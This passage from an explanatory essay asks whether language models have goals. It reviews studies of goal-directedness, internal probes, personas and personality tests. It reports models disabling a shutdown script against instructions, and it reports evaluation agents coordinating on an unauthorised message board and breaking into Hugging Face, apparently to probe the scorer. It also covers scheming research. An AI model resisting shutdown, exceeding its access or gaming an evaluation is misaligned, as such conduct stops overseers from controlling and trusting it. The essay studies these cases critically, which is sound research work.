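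Greater ability also did not mean greater effort in a task where the models had to plan and build two towers of similar height. A fifth of their actions went wrong at random, and a fifth of the updates they received contained an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers to someone else's plan almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models at the whole task, so they scored lower on effort.

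Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when prompted to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities would have allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues knocked down a half-built tower to see whether the models would start over. This suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. But a low score does not show that a model lacks goals, because the model may have been pursuing a different goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be trying to do so. Everitt and colleagues compare this to the way people and animals balance a task against saving energy.

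The results are weak evidence about today's systems. Newer models have replaced all eight models tested, and the researchers left out models trained to reason at length because those models often invented the results of their actions.

### Looking inside a model

An agent can also make bad moves because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues therefore studied both the behaviour and the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model received a text version of a grid and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like.

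The researchers first changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on how well the model moved. An agent that had only learned to go right, like the one in CoinRun, would have done much worse in a reflected grid.

They also added keys to some grids:

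- When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.
- When there was no door, so that the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of its moves that did not lead efficiently to the goal, 75 per cent went towards the key.
- When there were two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in matching grids without a key.

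The 75 per cent figure needs some caution because only about 3 per cent of the moves in those grids were inefficient. But the model does seem to have tended to move towards keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that its training had linked keys with progress in games, and that its instructions did not always override this. Langosco and colleagues' agents showed a similar tendency, for a more obvious reason. They had trained in mazes where keys were scarce and opening chests brought rewards. When keys were plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all, although they needed only half.

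To study the model's internal states, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's activity. The best general probe identified what was in each square with about 70 per cent accuracy. It was poor at identifying walls, but on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers treated the probe's output as the model's own map of the grid.

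They then checked whether the model's mistakes made sense on this map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the map. This could mean that the model was pursuing the goal with a blurred idea of where things were, but we don't know how often a wrong move would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. There are only four possible moves, and in an open grid two of them often bring the model closer to the goal, so chance could account for a good part of the 58 per cent. The model's moves also agreed with the real grid more often than with the map. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced each blurred position to a single square.

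Other probes were used to look for plans. From the model's activity just after it finished reasoning, a probe could predict its next move 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. From its activity before reasoning, a probe correctly predicted all of the next five moves in 7 per cent of cases, against about 0.1 per cent by chance. So the network contained some information about later moves before the model had written anything about them.

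A probe may read information that the network does not use. To test for this, researchers can change the internal record of where the goal is and see whether the model heads somewhere else, just as a robot should go to the baker's if we change its internal goal from milk to bread. Arghal and colleagues tried this by copying activity into the model from grids where the goal or the agent was in another place. The model's choices changed only when they copied activity into all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer where their probes had read the map had no effect. The information their probes found therefore correlates with the model's behaviour, but Arghal and colleagues have not yet shown that it guides that behaviour.

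### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, we can measure only how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it.

We can always describe a goal more finely. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or only "something yellow", without any idea of cheese. We can also ask whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. Experiments can answer some of these questions. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so "something yellow" describes its goal better than "a line" does. Each experiment leaves finer descriptions untested,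 but we only need to distinguish between descriptions whose differences matter to us.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a grid with no cheese, where a mouse looking for cheese moves just like one wandering about. The mouse's MEG score is then zero. MacDermott and colleagues had already warned that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence rather than the lack of a goal. An experimenter can put cheese in the grid and see whether the mouse goes to it, just as someone could release a mouse in front of Scheffler's cat.

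Their point about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice are after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects it to do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. An experimenter can replace one mouse with a dummy that follows a fixed route, but this shows only how the remaining mouse behaves towards a dummy. AI systems increasingly work alongside people and other AI systems, so this problem seriously limits the formal measures.

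Rajcic and Søgaard offer an experiment as evidence against probes. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. But the tasks only involved sorting points into two groups, so the networks weren't pursuing an outcome by different means. Networks can also store the same solution in very different weights, so a probe might still read something useful from the activity of one particular network.

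Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the verdict depends partly on the observer, and Orseau and colleagues themselves call their probabilities subjective. But an observer who decided that the CoinRun agent was trying to reach the end wall would have been wrong all 114 times, whatever formal model they preferred. Still, no test can list every goal that a system might have.

One proposal is to observe agents in realistic simulations without trying to identify their goals. This would avoid some cases of attributing goals that agents don't have, but it would make it harder to decide what to simulate, because the most informative situations are those in which two suspected goals would lead to different behaviour.

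### Models that avoid being shut down

Language models can seem to have the goal of avoiding shutdown, which would matter a great deal if they had it. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave several models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for another problem. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown, and more often without that instruction.

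When o3 disabled the shutdown script, it still had problems left to solve. A system whose only goal was to finish them would have disabled the script too, so the behaviour doesn't show that o3 was trying to stay switched on.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, set out to distinguish between these explanations. They read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during the same task and found that the model treated the maths problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. When they rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. The models also complied when the researchers removed the conflict and asked them to shut themselves down at the end of a task.

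These results are good evidence against a strong drive to stay running in these models, because such a drive should have survived a clearer instruction. They are weaker evidence against a slight preference for staying on, which a firm instruction might override. They also don't extend to every model. In a later Palisade paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) reported that some models still interfered when explicitly told not to, in some cases in up to 97 per cent of runs. The rate depended on how clear the instruction was, where it appeared, and how strongly the wording suggested self-preservation. Because the results are so sensitive to wording, testing a single version of the instructions provides very little evidence about a model's goals.

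Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. In the best-known anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have noticed some water and then a bird. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences, but he later studied films of the sessions and found that Nim's teachers had prompted many of his signs.

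A striking transcript of a language model is a single anecdote, like the story of Washoe and the swan, and the instructions may have prompted the behaviour, as Nim's teachers prompted his signs. Washoe's first encounter with the swan couldn't be repeated, but researchers can start a language model a thousand times from the same point and change one sentence of the instructions, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did.

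### The motive for an attack

It is harder to attribute a motive to behaviour that occurs outside a planned experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

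METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Either motive would give an agent a reason to break in, so the break-in doesn't show which one it had. The agents' written reasoning and searches are more informative. An agent that wanted the answers should lose interest in the scorer once it had them, while one that wanted to understand the scorer should keep studying it. The written reasoning can be mistaken, though, like the explanation Singer's friend might have given for his walk. A stronger test would be to repeat the evaluation in a sealed environment, give some agents the answers and others a full description of the scorer, and see which group stopped trying to break in.

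Even if METR is right, the agents may have wanted to understand the scorer only as a means to something else, most likely a high score, which the answers would also have given them. A motive that explains the attack as a whole also need not be the motive of each agent in it. Some of the 700 agents may have been trying to understand the scorer, while others may have joined only because other agents messaged them asking for help.

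## Is a language model's goal its own?

A company can run thousands of conversations with one language model at once. They all use the same weights, the numbers in the network that are set by training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Each conversation has its own text, and in each one the model displays a persona, a character given to it by training or instructions. We have to decide whether the individual is the weights, the conversation or the persona before we can ask whether a goal is its own.

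Suppose a travel company instructs a model to play Captain Reg, a retired ferry captain who gives holiday advice. A customer called Maria says she is afraid of flying and asks how to get from London to Lisbon. When the first train is full, the model finds a ferry to Spain and a coach from there. Reg recommends ferries to all his customers, whichever model plays him. This model also ends nearly every answer with a question, whether it is playing Reg or a tax adviser, and competing models don't.

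| Behaviour | If the individual is the trained weights | If the individual is Maria's conversation | If the individual is Captain Reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps Maria off planes | A response to one customer | The individual's | A response to one customer |
| Recommends ferries to everyone | A response to the company's instructions | The class's: every conversation with Reg does it | The individual's |
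| Ends answers with a question | The individual's | The class's: every conversation on these weights does it | A habit of the model that happens to play him |

The strongest sign of a goal here is that the route changes while the outcome, getting Maria to Lisbon without a plane, stays the same. It seems natural to attribute this goal to the conversation, since no other conversation run on the same weights has this goal.

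The philosopher David Chalmers (2026) defends a similar choice in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Hardware is a poor candidate because different computers may handle successive messages. A forum post, *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors*, explains his view by comparing the entity to an online shopping cart, which also runs on many computers but is still one cart that keeps its contents. Chalmers claims only that such an entity has "quasi-desires", which roughly means that we can interpret its behaviour as if it wanted things, whether or not it does.

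Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks that asking where an LLM interlocutor physically exists is a dead end. He may be right about the hardware, but it still matters which individual we attribute a goal to. Someone who says that "the model" wants to avoid planes could be attributing that goal to Maria's conversation or to the weights, and her conversation is very weak evidence about the weights.

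### Is it all role-play?

Another possibility is that only the character has goals, as Hamlet does. The best-known version of this view is in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). The paper starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. If the model receives the opening of a script that describes a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. Every new message becomes part of the script, so a user can unintentionally lead the model into a different role. For example, if the user steers the conversation towards a love triangle, the model may play the rejected lover.

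Shanahan and colleagues call the model a simulator and its characters simulacra. They compare the model to an improviser because it keeps open every character that fits the conversation so far, rather than settling on one at the start. Their evidence is a game of twenty questions in which the model has to "think of" an object. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player has it generate that last reply again, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, whereas a person who had really thought of an object would name the same one every time.

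We can test for goals in the same way. Suppose a model is writing a story in which a woman has set off down the road, and we have it continue from that point twenty times. If she buys milk in eight versions, avoids her brother's call in seven and visits a friend in five, her walk had no settled purpose when we stopped the story. If she goes for milk in all twenty, and still tries to get it when we add that the shop is shut, the model had settled on a purpose. So we can find out whether a character has a definite goal at a given moment, and the answer may differ from one conversation to the next. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a model could commit to its object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so they could do this.

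They argue that there is no real self behind the characters, only "role-play all the way down", and that the simulator has no goals, not even simulated ones. However, they were writing about base models, which have not yet been trained further to become commercial assistants. They also admit that the difference between playing a character who acts for itself and really acting for oneself starts to matter less once the system can send emails. For example, a model that plays a thief and has access to someone's bank account can really take the money.

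### Does training produce a stable character?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the further training mostly refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They cite some odd effects of training as evidence. One model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, but not if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. They explain these effects by proposing that the model learns what sort of person would give such answers. Similarly, a child learns to bully if praised for bullying, but learns to act if the praise is for playing a bully in a school play.

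Other researchers have looked for the character inside the network. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They generated 1,200 answers for each role by combining five sets of instructions with 240 questions, kept the answers in which the model took on the role, and averaged the network's activity over them. They then calculated which differences in activity best separated the roles.

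The roles differed mainly along a scale from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles like reviewer and consultant. Their order on this scale was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Each model's ordinary Assistant was close to the consultant end. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from that end, it became more likely to stop identifying itself as an AI and to answer fully as the character it had been told to play.

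This evidence is stronger than Arghal and colleagues' probe results, because changing the activity changed the behaviour. Marks and colleagues report a similar result from Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on "persona vectors", which are patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Adding such a pattern produces the trait, and both training and instructions can strengthen or weaken it.

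But a trait is not a goal, because a pattern for flattery in a network explains how it can come to flatter people, but not what outcome, if any, the flattery is for. The main axis also reveals little about any one model, since all three share it. Lu and colleagues found almost the same axis in Gemma's base model, so it probably existed before anyone trained Gemma to be an assistant. Some of this similarity may come from the method, because the base model was processing answers that the trained version had written. The models did differ in the traits closest to the ordinary Assistant, which included "calm" and "methodical" for Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" for Qwen, and "patient" and "diplomatic" for Llama.

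The character is also less stable than a person's usually is. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and practical questions, but drifted away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked how the model works. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

### Could the network have goals that its character lacks?

Even if the Assistant has goals, the network that produces it might have different ones. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about this. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. At the other, it is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and has no goals of its own. They don't know which view is closest to the truth.

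One of their intermediate cases is especially useful because it needs few assumptions. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking, and the model learns to try out different characters until the user seems interested. One of these characters, Captain Reg, might talk to a lonely customer for hours because he loves ferries. If anything had the goal of keeping the customer talking, it would be the mechanism that chose Reg, not Reg himself, and studying Reg's personality would not reveal that goal.

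Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a preference seems to spread beyond the Assistant. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant that the Assistant would do a task it usually prefers, a probability problem about dice, and tails meant one it usually avoids. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, half of them with heads and tails swapped, while the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent.

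The Assistant had not started speaking, so a preference that affected only the Assistant's lines should not have affected the coin flip. But tails led to a request for seriously harmful help. Marks and colleagues mention that trained models resist writing some kinds of very harmful text even outside conversations with a user, so the model may just have been steering the text away from harm. A better test would use two harmless tasks, one of which the model reliably chooses over the other.

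### What personality tests measure

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 language models two questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. One has 300 items and the other has 44. The researchers combined 50 short biographies ("My favorite food is mushroom ravioli...") with five ways of introducing each item and five ways of presenting the possible answers, which gave 1,250 response profiles for each model.

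Models trained to follow instructions did better than models without that training. For Flan-PaLM 62B, the standard measures of reliability averaged in the mid to high 0.90s, where 1 is perfect. Cronbach's alpha, one of these measures, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for PaLM 62B, the same model without instruction training. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90 in GPT-4o, compared with about zero in the Llama 2 base models.

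These figures don't show that a model has one stable personality. For a questionnaire with *k* items, Cronbach's alpha is:

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

Suppose there are only two items, "I am talkative" and "I like parties". In half the profiles a model gives both a 5, and in the other half it gives both a 1. Each item has a variance of 4, and the total score, which is always 10 or 2, has a variance of 16. Alpha is therefore 2 × (1 − 8/16) = 1, which is perfect reliability, although the model's answers describe an extreme extravert in half the profiles and an extreme introvert in the rest.

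This makes sense for people, because each profile comes from a different person, and we want a test to give different people different scores. In Serapio-García and colleagues' study, all 1,250 profiles came from one model. The high figures show that it could play many characters, each consistently. Alpha would be undefined for a model that gave the same answers whatever its biography, because its total score would have no variance. The researchers had to remove two items for one model because its answers to them never varied.

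When a system's answers shift with the prompt, what reliability means depends on the individual. Maria's conversation is reliable if it gives the same answer when she asks again fifty messages later. Captain Reg is reliable if he gives similar answers whichever model plays him. The weights can be reliable even if their answers change with the instructions, as long as the answers change in the same way each time and do not depend on irrelevant details, such as whether the options are numbered 1 to 5 or lettered A to E. A researcher could measure how a model's answers vary across roles and situations, once with each of two sets of wordings, and correlate the results, much as Shoda and colleagues did with the children at camp.

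### Do models act as they describe themselves?

A model's answers to a questionnaire may be reliable yet unrelated to its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with behaviour in 12 instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Each model answered three times under every combination of three sets of instructions and three levels of randomness, giving 27 outputs per condition.

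The tasks came from psychology. In one, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some would deduct points. In another, the researchers recorded whether the model changed its opinion on a moral dilemma after being told that the user disagreed. Others tested whether the model showed social bias and whether its confidence matched its accuracy.

Only about 24 per cent of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82 per cent of all its links in the expected direction.

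Han and colleagues also instructed the models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but they were hardly any more likely to give way to the user in the moral dilemmas. Serapio-García and colleagues found that instructions about personality did affect the social media posts that models wrote. The two results are compatible, because writing a cheerful post is another way of describing a cheerful character, whereas changing one's answer under pressure is not.

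The study is good evidence against taking a model's description of itself at face value, but weaker evidence that models have no stable character. If self-reports and behaviour were not linked, we would expect only about 5 per cent of the links tested to be significant at the usual threshold, so 24 per cent suggests that some exist, even if they differ from the human ones. The figures for single models come from comparing each model with itself across repeated runs, so if a model describes itself the same way every time, its self-reports can't predict how its behaviour varies. The researchers also left out models trained to reason at length.

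Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that writes "I want to help" has not made a claim about its goals, but this wouldn't show that it has no goals. We can find out whether a rat wants the food even though it means nothing by pressing a lever.

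### One model, every model or the instructions?

Harold Kelley and Russell Ackoff did not have language models in mind when they developed their criteria. Applying them to one is analysis rather than an experimental result, but it helps show which experiments are missing.

We can make Kelley's three comparisons for a language model by comparing it with other models, changing its instructions and running it repeatedly. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Its instructions explained what the letters for "key" and "door" meant, which may have suggested that keys were worth having. In the table below, 17 per cent is the real result and the other percentages are invented. In the second and fourth columns, the instructions call the key a pebble.

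| This model, "key" | This model, "pebble" | Other models, "key" | Other models, "pebble" | Where the explanation probably lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16 | 18 | 17 | All models: they tend to pick things up |
| 17 | 2 | 18 | 2 | The instructions: the word "key" attracts any model |
| 17 | 16 | 1 | 1 | This model: it tends to pick things up |
| 17 | 2 | 1 | 1 | This model's response to keys |

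Unlike the table, repeated runs in each grid would show whether the model picks up the key about one time in six in every grid, or every time in a few grids and never in the rest. In the second case, the explanation probably has something to do with those grids.

Part of this comparison already exists for personality questionnaires. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that recent models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. A model's description of itself as friendly and calm is therefore mostly evidence of how companies train their models.

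Instructions can also supply a goal outright. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including words about taking care not to reveal the model's secret goal. The model continued that the goal was "making paperclips", a standard example in stories and essays about AI that goes wrong. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that training had rewarded this goal. The model had been given its position, like the students assigned to defend Castro in Jones and Harris's experiment, and almost any model that knew the stories might have written something similar.

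Researchers can also make a comparison with language models that Singer could not make with people, because they can repeat a single act. A researcher can save Maria's conversation just before the ferry suggestion and continue it a hundred times, changing one fact in each copy. In one copy the ferry is cheaper than the train, and in another Maria has got over her fear of flying.

### Who chooses the goal?

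In Ackoff's hierarchy, the model in Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments is at most purposive in his narrow sense, because it chose its moves but the researchers told it which square to reach. Maria likewise told the model where she wanted to go.

Ackoff's test for a purposeful system is whether it pursues different goals in the same conditions, and language models pass it too easily. They usually pick each word partly at random, so a model told to do whatever it likes may write a poem in one run and a crossword in the next, much like the computer with the roulette wheel. Turning off the randomness doesn't help, since the model would then write the same poem nearly every time, so we need to look for a pattern in what it chooses.

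Suppose a coding assistant keeps writing tests for programs although nobody has asked it to. Is it pursuing a goal that it chose, such as making sure that the programs work? We should first check that no hidden instruction asks for tests and that the behaviour persists when the task is reworded. If the assistant has this goal, it should look for another way to check the program when it can't create test files. When good tests already exist, it should not add more, because an assistant that does is probably repeating something that training rewarded. It should also sometimes give up something else, such as finishing quickly, to check the program. If the goal belongs to the model's weights, the same pattern should appear whichever character the model plays.

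Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for evidence of beliefs and desires in internal representations and dispositions to act. The checks on the coding assistant test only its dispositions to act. The case for attributing a goal to it would be stronger if researchers also found a representation of "the program works" inside the network, changed it to "the program is short", and saw the assistant start deleting lines instead.

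Training gave the assistant its concern for working programs, but that doesn't by itself make the goal the company's, since people also get many of their goals from parents and teachers. Where a goal came from matters less than whether the system can now weigh it against others and sometimes drop it. If the assistant will keep writing tests until someone retrains it, whatever it learns about their usefulness, the company has chosen its goal. If it stops because it has found that the tests aren't catching any errors, it is at least choosing its means. To show that it also chooses its ends, we would have to see it give up goals it could still reach in favour of others that nobody gave it, in a pattern that chance and its instructions don't explain.

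None of this would show that the assistant is conscious of its goal or responsible for pursuing it. Being conscious of a goal means experiencing wanting something, and a system might pursue an outcome flexibly without experiencing anything. Responsibility normally requires understanding what one is doing and why it might be wrong. A dog that steals food has a goal and is probably conscious, but we hold its owner responsible rather than the dog.
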